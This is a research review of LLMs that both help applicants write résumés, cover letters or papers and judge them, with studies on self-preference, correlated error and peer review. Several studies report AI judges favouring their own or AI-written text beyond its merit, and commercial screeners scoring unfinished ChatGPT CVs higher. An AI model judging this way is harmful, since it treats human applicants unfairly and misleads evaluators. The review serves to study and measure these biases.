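# AI systems that serve both sides of a contested evaluation

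## How one AI system comes to serve both sides

In a contested evaluation, the person being judged wants a good result and the judge wants an accurate one. Examples include hiring, the peer review of scientific papers, the grading of coursework and the handling of insurance claims. Applicants (the job seekers, authors, students or claimants being judged) have long had help from friends, tutors and paid advisers, and evaluators (the people or organisations judging them) from clerks and assistants. Both now also use large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large bodies of text and can write, rewrite and assess documents. A few companies make most of the popular LLMs, so both sides sometimes get help from the same model or firm. A shared system is an AI model, product or vendor that helps both the applicant and the evaluator in the same evaluation.

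Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper, wants a job at a haulage company. She pastes her résumé and the company's advertisement into a chatbot and asks for a stronger version. The chatbot adds a short summary at the start, moves her payroll experience to the top and repeats several of the advertisement's terms. Ruth corrects a date and uploads the new résumé. The company has about three hundred applications for the post, close to the 291 per hire that Axios (2026) reports for recruiters, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Nobody there has time to read them all, so the company subscribes to a screening product. The product's vendor has no LLM of its own, so its software sends each résumé to an LLM developer's servers for scoring. Without Ruth or the company knowing, the model that scores her résumé happens to be the one that rewrote it an hour earlier.

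If Ruth had paid a careers adviser, she would have been the adviser's principal, meaning the person an agent acts for and owes loyalty to. The haulage company would likewise be the principal of a recruiter it hired. If one person acted as both adviser and recruiter for the same vacancy, Ruth and the company would each have good reason to object. Whether either has reason to object to the software depends on what the two sides share.

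### How a language model scores a document

An AI judge is an LLM prompted in ordinary prose to score, rank or compare applications. The screening software assembles a prompt from an instruction (rate this candidate for this post from 1 to 10), a list of criteria and the application. It then extracts the number from the model's reply and sorts the candidates by it.

An LLM may also write the criteria. In a hiring audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 turned 14 Indian job advertisements into lists of required and preferred qualifications, and four other models assessed 210 résumés. Each model scored each résumé 20 times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same request even at the setting meant to suppress randomness. Despite this variation, different models can still largely agree. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling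 and colleagues, 2026), nine AI judges scored candidates from 1 to 10 and put them in much the same order, with an average rank correlation above 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Instead of scoring documents, an AI judge can choose between two of them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) asked an AI judge which of two summaries of the same candidate was stronger. The study put the summaries in random order because LLMs often favour a text for its position. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older models judged the same pairs of answers in both orders and picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

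### How many applicants and employers use AI

On the applicant's side, 46% of graduating seniors in the United States used AI in their job search, according to the 2026 student survey by NACE, an association of college careers offices and employers. The figure for the class of 2025 was 33%, and NACE found that most of those users used it for help with a cover letter or résumé.

Estimates of how many employers use AI in recruiting differ widely. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, which also sells AI training, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Resume Genius, a company that sells a résumé builder, reported in June 2026 that 87% of US hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, since a manager can use a chatbot that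 the organisation hasn't adopted. The SHRM figure is safer to use, because Resume Genius gains when job seekers worry about automated screening, and its page gives the sample as 1,500 people in one place and 1,000 in another.

These surveys count users on each side but do not show how often an applicant and an employer use the same model, though there are grounds for thinking it is not rare. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* breaks down Pew's figures, with ChatGPT at 44% of adults and Google's Gemini at 24%, so roughly nine in ten chatbot users have used ChatGPT. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) only hypothesizes that many smaller companies and government agencies screen applicants with general-purpose LLMs as the developers supply them.

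### Degrees of sharing

The loosest tie is between two models of the same family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Ruth's chatbot might run on the developer's newest model and the screening product on a cheaper one from the same family. The two sides would then share habits of judgment about what a good summary sounds like. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own text. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token (a word or part of a word).

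Bias also depends on how closely the writer and judge are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on one LLM's writing and had a related LLM judge the results. Their index of bias averaged 23.6% when the writer and judge were the same model, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. Both experiments used models that are now old, on general questions rather than job applications, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In more recent work on hiring by Pagan and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored cover letters alone and ranked its own about two places above the midpoint of eleven writers, and those of the related Gemini 3 Flash nearly as high. Other judges also rated both writers well, so some of that lead may reflect the quality of the letters.

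In Ruth's own case, the two sides are a step closer because they use the same model, though through separate accounts. The same numerical parameters produce the rewrite and the score, so the habits of judgment behind them are identical. The two sides may have little else in common. Ruth's conversation and the screening request sit in different accounts, and ordinarily nothing passes between them. The developer earns something from each side, but it sells both a general-purpose service. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run it, Ruth and the haulage company may not even share a supplier.

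One company might sell résumé help to job seekers and screening to employers, promising Ruth a better chance and the haulage company an accurate shortlist. The company would earn income from both products, but they could run on quite different models. The commercial tie would then be closer than in Ruth's actual case, while their assessments would be less alike. A closer business relationship therefore does not always mean a closer resemblance between writer and judge.

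*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a two-sided market in which a platform may find jobs for a seeker and candidates for a recruiter. The platform's operator can hold Ruth's searches, drafts and past applications alongside the recruiter's clicks and rejections. It may also hold the lowest salary Ruth would take and the highest the company would pay, each of which is valuable to the other party.

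In the closest form of sharing, a single agent acts for both sides. One piece of software would take instructions from both Ruth and the haulage company, conduct the interview and settle the pay. Among human intermediaries, this would be dual agency. The two sides share the agent's loyalty, or a claim to it. Fortune (2026) predicts that a job seeker's "AI twin" will apply before the person does. If each side had its own twin, each twin would still have only one principal, even if both ran on the same model. The problem of loyalty begins when one agent answers to two principals. Such an agent is still largely a prospect. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded establishes that software can safely make the final hiring decision alone, and an agent that bargained for both parties would need at least that much competence.

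### Conflict of interest and correlated error

These arrangements can go wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is a conflict of interest, where a person, firm or agent owes something to both sides and is pulled two ways by a duty or an incentive. The conflict exists even if every decision so far has been fair. The other is a correlated error, where two copies of a model make the same mistake because they are copies, which can happen without any motive. Suppose the model overrates a certain bookkeeping certificate. Ruth's chatbot moves the certificate to the top of her résumé, and the screening product awards marks for it. Nobody has favoured Ruth, and an honest charity running the same model would get the same result.

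Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one in three by chance. When the researchers used one model to mark another, it tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

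They also had 20 LLMs rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. A model's error on a pair is its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer added only 0.02, which is within statistical noise, while greater accuracy in both models clearly raised the correlation. The 0.65 probably somewhat overstates how much the models' own faults overlap, because any mistake by the human rater affects every model's error. Even so, the result suggests that the haulage company could switch to another developer's model and still have much of the same error.

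Adding judges helps less than one would expect, for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10 / 2.89).

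Correlated error therefore begins before there is any sharing, and conflict of interest becomes serious only further along.

| What the two sides have in common | Correlated error | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that both use an LLM | Present | None |
| Two models of one family | Usually greater | Slight: one developer has customers on both sides |
| One model in separate accounts | Greatest | Slight, and absent if no supplier is common to both |
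| Two products of one vendor | Depends on the models underneath | Real: the vendor earns from opposing promises |
| One platform with both sides' data | Depends on the models underneath | Real, and the operator has the means to act on it |
| One agent for both | Nothing separate to catch a mistake | Direct: the agent has two principals |

### The case for sharing

There are legitimate reasons to let both sides use the same system. An applicant who writes badly may still be a good bookkeeper, and a clearer résumé gives the evaluator a better view of the applicant's abilities. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wiles and others in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring.

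Equal access is another reason to let one system serve both sides. Pagan and colleagues simulated a market in which the stronger candidates all used a small free model for their cover letters and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2, a more capable model. In this worst-case pairing, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place on the shortlist because of the difference in tools. That particular loss would have disappeared if everyone had used the same tool. Keeping the best writing model away from applicants because employers also use it would most hurt those who cannot pay for a substitute. A model that writes well can also be a good judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best writers in the experiment, and when the judges could see the CV as well as the letter, its rankings depended less on which model had written the letter than any other judge's did.

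The most ambitious claim is that serving both sides improves matching, and it applies mainly to platforms. For a good match, Ruth must be both able to do the job and willing to take it, and an intermediary that sees only one side has to guess about the other. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Zhao and Wei point out that clicks and applications mix up what people saw, what they wanted and what they were qualified for, and that a better score on a platform's private records does not prove better hiring. Wiles and Horton, cited by Pagan and colleagues, tested the claim more directly and found that when both sides of a market had generative AI, the number of applications rose but matching did not become more efficient.

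## An experiment on résumés written and judged by the same model

In Ruth's case, the same model rewrites a résumé and then scores it. Xu and colleagues tested nearly the same situation to measure self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself by more than the text's quality warrants. Their October 2025 abstract put the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 92%. A fuller version, revised in February 2026, puts it at 67% to 82%, and the figures below come from that version. These figures are easy to misread without knowing how the experiment worked.

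### How the experiment worked

The researchers began with 2,484 anonymised résumés that users of LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, had written before LLMs were in common use. They dropped those with no usable summary, which left 2,245 across 24 occupations. They changed only the summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves, because it leaves far more room for style than the lists of employers, dates and degrees.

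Nine models each wrote a new summary for every résumé without seeing the human-written one. Each summary had to be between 30 and 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human summaries, because AI judges often reward length. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries, its own and one written by either the human or another model.

The two summaries could differ in content as well as style. In one published example, the human summary says the writer wants a job in customer service and is good at solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person mentions a degree, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that sees only the summaries gets more information from the second, and a human recruiter might well prefer it too. The researchers therefore needed a measure that separates favouritism from quality.

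### Two measures of bias

The simpler measure is the raw gap in selection rates:

raw gap = *P*(chosen | the judge wrote it) − *P*(chosen | someone else wrote it)

Each comparison has one winner, so if the judge picks its own text with probability *p*, the other text wins with probability 1 − *p*, and the gap is 2*p* − 1. A gap of 82 points means that *p* is 0.91, so the judge picks its own text about 91 times in 100, or about ten times as often as the other text. The paper describes such gaps as the judge being so many per cent "more likely" to choose its own text, which is misleading, because a judge that was 82% more likely to pick its own text would do so only about 65 times in 100.

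The second measure asks the same question about summaries of equal merit:

adjusted gap = *P*(chosen | the judge wrote it, and it is the better text) − *P*(chosen | someone else wrote it, and it is the better text)

Nobody can observe merit directly, so the researchers estimated this gap with a conditional logistic regression, a statistical model of which option in a pair wins. The regression takes in measurable features of each summary, such as its word count, its tone, its use of pronouns and how closely it matches the rest of the résumé. It also includes a marker for the judge's own text. The coefficient on that marker, *b*, is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks its own text when the two summaries are equal on all the other features. The adjusted gap follows from it:

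adjusted gap = (*e*^*b* − 1) / (*e*^*b* + 1)

For GPT-4o, *b* was 2.305. That makes *e*^*b* about 10, so the odds are ten to one and the gap is 9/11, or about 82 percentage points.

This adjustment relies on features such as word counts and tone scores, which are rough measures of how well a summary makes someone's case and could easily miss the one qualification that matters. Some of the adjusted gap may still be a difference in quality, and later studies have challenged findings of self-preference on that ground.

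### The judge's own text against human text

On the raw measure, every model except the smallest of the nine, LLaMA 3.2-1B, favoured its own summaries over human ones, by 26 to 98 points. The table gives the adjusted gaps in percentage points, calculated from the published coefficients with the formula above. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Model wrote the summary from scratch | Model polished the human summary |
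|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 12 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −1 | −6 |

The last column comes from a robustness check in which the model received the human summary and had to improve its clarity and wording without adding or removing any claim. Most people probably use a chatbot in roughly this way, as Ruth did. The check also removes most of the problem of extra facts. GPT-4o's gap fell the most, so its preference for its own summaries probably depended a good deal on their content. The six models at the top of the table still chose their own polished versions 73% to 84% of the time.

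Bias rose with model size, going from about zero to 12 to 79 points among the three LLaMA models. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to stylistic features that resemble their own. A simpler explanation for the smallest models' low bias is that they can hardly tell the summaries apart, so their choices have little to do with the text and look unbiased. The regression's measure of fit, which runs from 0 (the features explain none of a judge's choices) to 1 (they explain all of them), was 0.915 for GPT-4o, 0.059 for LLaMA 3.2-3B and 0.005 for LLaMA 3.2-1B.

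As a second check on quality, 18 paid participants from the survey site Prolific compared summaries without knowing who had written them. Even where these raters thought the human summary was better, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own. This is better evidence of bias than the regression because it doesn't depend on a list of features, but the sample was small. Each of the six pairings of writers had only three raters, who each judged 30 pairs, so no pairing received more than 90 human judgments.

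### The judge's own text against another model's

A judge that favored all AI prose equally could produce every result in the table. Testing for self-preference in the strict sense requires the judge to choose between its own text and another model's. The researchers ran that comparison with three models, and the results were mixed.

DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over LLaMA 3.3-70B's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28. GPT-4o favoured its own over LLaMA's by 45 points but preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39, choosing them about 70% of the time. LLaMA showed almost no preference. These gaps shrank sharply after the adjustment for quality. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries fell to 15.5 points over LLaMA's and 12 over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's preference for its own over LLaMA's fell to about 5 points, which is within statistical noise, though it still preferred DeepSeek-V3's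 to its own by about 18.

In the polishing check, GPT-4o preferred the versions polished by DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA to its own, by more than 20 points in each case, and both of those models also preferred their own versions to GPT-4o's. Because the two judges in each pair favoured the same version, similar preferences explain these results better than each model's bias towards its own text. DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA were the only pair in which each model favoured its own version, by 8.5 and 6 points, which means choosing it about 54 and 53 times in 100.

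Measured against human ratings, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's, but the results were inconclusive. LLaMA's estimated gap against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

Most of the 67 to 82 points therefore probably comes from a preference for AI writing in general, with a much smaller and less reliable bonus for using the judge's own model. If Ruth had used a different developer's chatbot, she would probably have kept most of her advantage over a bookkeeper who wrote without help. The paper does not report a direct test of this, in which each judge would choose between a human summary and one by some other model.

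### The simulated shortlist

To see how the bias might affect actual candidates, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. Each run drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each of them twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge received the ten summaries in random order and had to pick exactly four for interview. They ran this 30 times in each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B as judges. An unbiased judge would on average pick two summaries of each kind.

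Averaged over the three judges, candidates with the judge's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, Ruth's line of work, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the automobile trade. Read literally, these figures mean that the AI summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on the shortlist. However, the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points. If the 23% and 60% are gaps between the two groups' shares of the places, the AI summaries took between 2.5 and 3.2 of the four.

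On either reading, the simulation gave style more influence than it would usually have. The two groups were equally qualified by design, so only the summaries could separate them, whereas in a real pool differences in experience would decide many of the places. The simulation also included no applicants who had used a model other than the judge. Given the mixed results between models, such applicants might have done nearly as well as those who used the judge's model, or better.

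### The two remedies

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to self-recognition. Earlier research had found that LLMs can often recognise their own text, and that models that are better at this tend to favour their own text more. Both remedies they tried aim at this ability.

One was an added instruction to the judge not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés, and to look only at the quality of the content. GPT-4o's adjusted gap against human text fell from 82 points to 61, DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60 and LLaMA 3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. The instruction is very easy to add, and it worked well for LLaMA, but GPT-4o still chose its own text about 80 times in 100. The result is also weak support for self-recognition as the cause, because the instruction referred to humans and AI in general, not to the judge's own writing. A judge that favored AI prose in general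 might have responded the same way.

The other remedy was a majority vote among the judge and the two small models with little or no bias, LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. This cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 30, LLaMA 3.3-70B's from 79 to 23 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 29.

These reductions are much larger, but they may occur only because the two small models sometimes outvote the large one, not because any model has become a better judge. Suppose the small models choose at random, as their near-zero measures of fit suggest. Both will vote for the AI summary in a quarter of the pairs and for the human one in another quarter. In the remaining half they will split, and the large model will decide. This alone would cut GPT-4o's gap in half, to 41 points.

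The reported gap of 30 points is lower still. One possible reason is that the two small models agree with each other more than half the time, perhaps because both tend to pick whichever summary comes first. GPT-4o would then have the deciding vote in only about 37% of the pairs (30/82).

Adding random votes would reduce the judge's accuracy as well as its bias. If GPT-4o could pick the better of two summaries 90 times in 100, a majority vote of GPT-4o and two random voters would pick it only 70 times. The paper reports the panel's bias but not its accuracy, so the reduction of more than half is not yet evidence that voting makes screening fairer. A more convincing panel would consist of judges that are good at the task and have different biases. Whether an employer could assemble one is left to the discussion of safeguards.

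### Limits of the experiment

Most of the models in the experiment date from 2024, several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. The judges saw only a summary of a few dozen words from each résumé. They also had no job description, so "stronger" could only mean stronger in general. A haulage company screening bookkeepers would supply the whole résumé and a list of requirements, so the judge could consider more than the prose.

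In the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, newer models scored each application against a job advertisement. When they saw only the letter, the best-liked writing model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain for any writing model was 0.12. Some judges still favoured their own letters with the CV in view. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own 0.22 points above its average and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference. On the CVs alone, the same judges scored well-matched candidates about 2.25 points above moderately matched ones. Using the judge's own model therefore made at most about a tenth as much difference as qualifications did, enough to settle a close call but seldom more. Because models wrote all of the letters, the experiment can't show whether newer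 judges still prefer AI text to human text, which was the largest effect in the earlier study.

### A test of two commercial products

Employers mostly buy screening software as a finished product that combines a model with the vendor's own prompts and scoring rules. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports a test of two such products, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group ran the test in January and February 2026 on free trial accounts.

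Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the method. Staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist on each platform, using the text of the group's own past vacancies. Two employees served as the candidates, one for each role. Each wrote a plain CV covering education and work experience, and also had ChatGPT write one from a list of previous jobs and the full advertisement. The candidates then submitted each version once to each of the ten listings for their role.

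The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms. On Talenteria, the technologist's own CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, while the ChatGPT version scored 4.57 every time except once, when it scored 4.4. The legal officer's own CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23, while the ChatGPT version scored as high as about 9.2, and its scores varied by no more than 0.44 points. On Manatal, the technologist's own CV usually got a 28% match, and the ChatGPT version got either 55% or 78%.

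The higher scores did not come from better information. Privacy International had left the ChatGPT CVs unedited, and the technologist's CV had only a placeholder in square brackets where the qualifications should have been. The legal officer's CV had similar gaps.

Scores for the same document also varied enough to change the outcome. In a later phase, the group set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6 and to send anyone who scored above 9 to the offer pile. Under those thresholds, the legal officer's own CV would have failed in two of the ten original submissions, and the ChatGPT version's highest score would have earned the same person an offer. The software did not apply the thresholds consistently, sending only some of the technologist applications that scored 2.83 to the reject folder.

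Talenteria (2026) said in a published reply that its scoring used OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models at the time of the test. ChatGPT had therefore written the CVs and OpenAI models had scored them, much as in Ruth's case, although the test doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT. The company now uses GPT-5-family models, draws more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override the score. It denies favouring AI-written CVs on purpose. Its explanation is that a CV that closely follows an advertisement's wording contains more matching terms. Manatal did not reply, and the test does not establish which model its product uses.

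Talenteria's explanation is plausible, and the test can't rule it out. ChatGPT had the advertisement in front of it when it wrote, while the plain CVs don't seem to have been tailored to the post, so the two versions differed in both their author and their fit to the advertisement. Separating these effects would take at least two more CVs for each person, one tailored by hand by the candidate and one written from the same advertisement by another developer's model. The test was also very small, with only two candidates. Submitting one CV ten times shows how noisy the scoring is, but only for one candidate. The test does establish that two products on sale in early 2026 gave higher scores to CVs with blanks where the facts should have been.

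## Favouritism or better writing

In both the résumé experiment and the test of commercial products, AI-written text beat human text. The judge may have favoured its own writing, or AI writing in general, or the AI version may have been better. If the judge favours its own writing, the haulage company can switch to another developer's model. If every model favours AI writing, switching will do little for the bookkeeper who wrote without help. And if the AI versions are better, a preference for them may not be a fault.

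### Own text or any AI text

To tell whether a judge model prefers its own text or AI text in general, evaluators need to have it compare its own version of a text with a human version, and another model's version with the same human version. Suppose it picks its own version 80 times in 100 and the other model's 78 times. The two-point difference is its preference for its own text. The rest of its version's lead over the human version comes from something the two AI versions share.

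The hiring studies described so far don't settle the matter, and the clearest version of the comparison comes from outside hiring.

Laurito and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), later published in the journal PNAS, collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models each wrote their own description of every item, then chose between each AI description and the human one, seeing every pair in both orders. Each model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges picked GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, so a quality that people also saw can't explain the models' preference.

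The original paper did not concentrate on whether each model had a further preference for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, worked that out from the published counts. Some writers please every judge, and some judges pick AI text more readily than others, so the analysis allows for both:

share of wins = overall average + writer's effect + judge's effect + own-text bonus

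Each model's text was compared with the human description. Because all five models both wrote and judged, the bonus can be calculated as the average win rate when a model judged its own text minus the average when it judged another model's.

| Kind of text | AI wins when the writer judged | AI wins when another model judged | Own-text bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
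| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three kinds of text, the bonus was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a true bonus of five points, so the result rules out a large effect in this setting but not one of two or three points. The order of the two descriptions also strongly influenced several judges' choices. In the four cases where the records allowed a check, Żatuchin found that removing the choices decided by order barely changed the average own-text difference.

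These models are now old, and a product description contains little that a judge could disagree with. Żatuchin contrasts the result with an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), where models received a question and two background passages, one of them written by a model, and the own-text bonus was 14.8 points. But a passage a model writes to answer a question restates the model's existing answer, so a preference for its own text looks the same as agreement with its own answer. A résumé falls between the two cases. Ruth's chatbot improved her wording, but it also treated her payroll experience as the most important, and the same model is likely to do so again when it scores her.

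### Favouritism or plain error

A judge that picks its own answer over a better one isn't necessarily favouring itself. If a model couldn't solve a mathematics problem, it may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, in which case it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduced a control for this, which gives the judge the same question again but replaces its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer.

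Write *s*(*A*, *B*) for the probability that the judge votes for answer *A* over answer *B*. For each question where the judge's own answer is worse than some reference answer,

excess = *s*(own worse answer, reference) − *s*(another model's worse answer, reference)

The measure of self-preference is the average excess over all such questions. Suppose that on three questions the judge gives its own wrong answers a 60%, 40% and 20% chance of beating the right ones. The average is 40%, and earlier studies would have counted all of it as self-preference. If the judge gives another model's wrong answers a 55%, 38% and 15% chance, the average is 36%. The excess is then four percentage points, so ordinary error accounts for nine-tenths of the apparent favouritism.

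The real results look much like this example. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with the control added. Their main table covers 50 combinations of judge and task, not counting news summaries. Across these, judges gave their own inferior answers an average 38.8% chance of winning, only 4.8 points more than they gave other models' inferior answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 20 points *less* often than other models' inferior ones.

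The paper explains its best-known figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract says that the findings that stay statistically significant cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which suggests that most of it survived. The introduction attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, which would mean that most of it disappeared. The results support the introduction. In the table, 89.6% is the average percentage by which the control reduced self-preference across 50 combinations, and the conclusion puts the surviving part at 10.4%. Some reductions exceed 100%, so the figure is an average of very different cases and not a fixed share of any one judge's bias.

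About half of the experiments still showed a significant excess, and it tended to be greater in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess was 23 points for LLaMA 3.3-70B and 19 for Qwen 2.5-72B, both of which also served as judges in the résumé experiment.

This control is harder to apply to résumés, because they have no right answer and somebody has to decide which summary is worse. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used a majority vote of three other LLMs. That would work poorly for comparing human and AI résumés, because any preference for AI prose that LLMs share would bias the vote too, so human recruiters would have to decide. The small human check by Xu and colleagues provides half of the comparison, since it found judges choosing their own summaries even where people preferred the human one. The other half, how often the same judges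 would have chosen another model's summary in those cases, is still unknown.

The résumé effect is too large to be explained by guessing, however. A judge that cannot tell two summaries apart will pick its own about half the time, but GPT-4o picked its own about 91% of the time. Some feature of the text consistently influenced its choice, and the missing half of the comparison would show whether that feature is peculiar to GPT-4o's writing.

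### Results from current models

Another way to hold quality constant is to keep the text and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models from four developers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven.

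| Model | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | Places gained when it judged itself | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
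| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. A simple count of wins is misleading, as the last column shows. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen 3.8 27B seldom ranked itself above any rival, but it still ranked its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

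This is better evidence of self-preference than a raw win rate, and it comes from models still in use. It has two weaknesses as a guide to hiring. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could move an answer several places. The answers also contain medical opinions, and a judge may rank its own answer highly because the judge agrees with the advice, as in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The researchers had not finished checking the results against physicians' rankings, so nobody yet knows whether the model that wrote an answer ranked it more accurately than the other seven judges did.

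An employer who replaces general impressions with a checklist may not remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that answer yes or no to one criterion at a time. A computer program could check some of the criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test, but self-preference persisted. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although its verdicts on code were right 97% of the time and wrongful passes were rare. On instructions such as the one about commas, its ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval that included no bias.

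The bias mattered more where the criteria called for judgment. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with criteria that physicians might argue about, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself about four points more than a panel of judges did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant bias towards itself. In a hiring checklist, self-preference would probably affect scores for "communicates clearly" more than scores for "has three years of payroll experience", which is close to an objective criterion.

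### AI on both sides of peer review

Scientific peer review offers evidence from real decisions, because many authors and reviewers already use LLMs. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three leading machine-learning conferences. They used each text's vocabulary to estimate how much of it an LLM had written, and counted texts with estimates above 15% as AI-assisted.

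ICLR, one of the three conferences, makes the papers it rejects public, so its records include weak papers as well as strong ones. In 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews there scored human-written papers 0.253 points higher than human reviews did on a ten-point scale, and AI-assisted papers 0.629 points higher. The difference of 0.376 points, the most striking result, looks like extra leniency towards AI-assisted work.

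But AI-assisted papers were more common among weak papers, making up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. AI-assisted reviews also gave weak papers higher scores than other reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points in the weakest group and almost nothing in the strongest. AI-assisted reviews can therefore appear to favour AI-assisted papers when they are only more lenient towards weak papers.

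The researchers controlled for differences between papers by comparing scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency fell from 0.376 points to 0.096, which was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). They also split the papers into four bands of quality, using a human review set aside for the purpose, and found no significant difference in any band.

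That is good evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because each of the two middle bands contained only about 65 AI-assisted papers. Separate regressions in the same study, which compared different papers within each band, still found about half a point of extra leniency for middling papers. The study also can't test whether a model favours its own writing, because the method detects LLM vocabulary but not which model produced it, and a human reviewer settled on the score.

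When the researchers had GPT-4o write whole reviews by itself, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. It seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.625 points across all ICLR submissions, but not among the accepted ones. Giving every paper a similar score helps weak papers most, and weak papers were more often AI-assisted.

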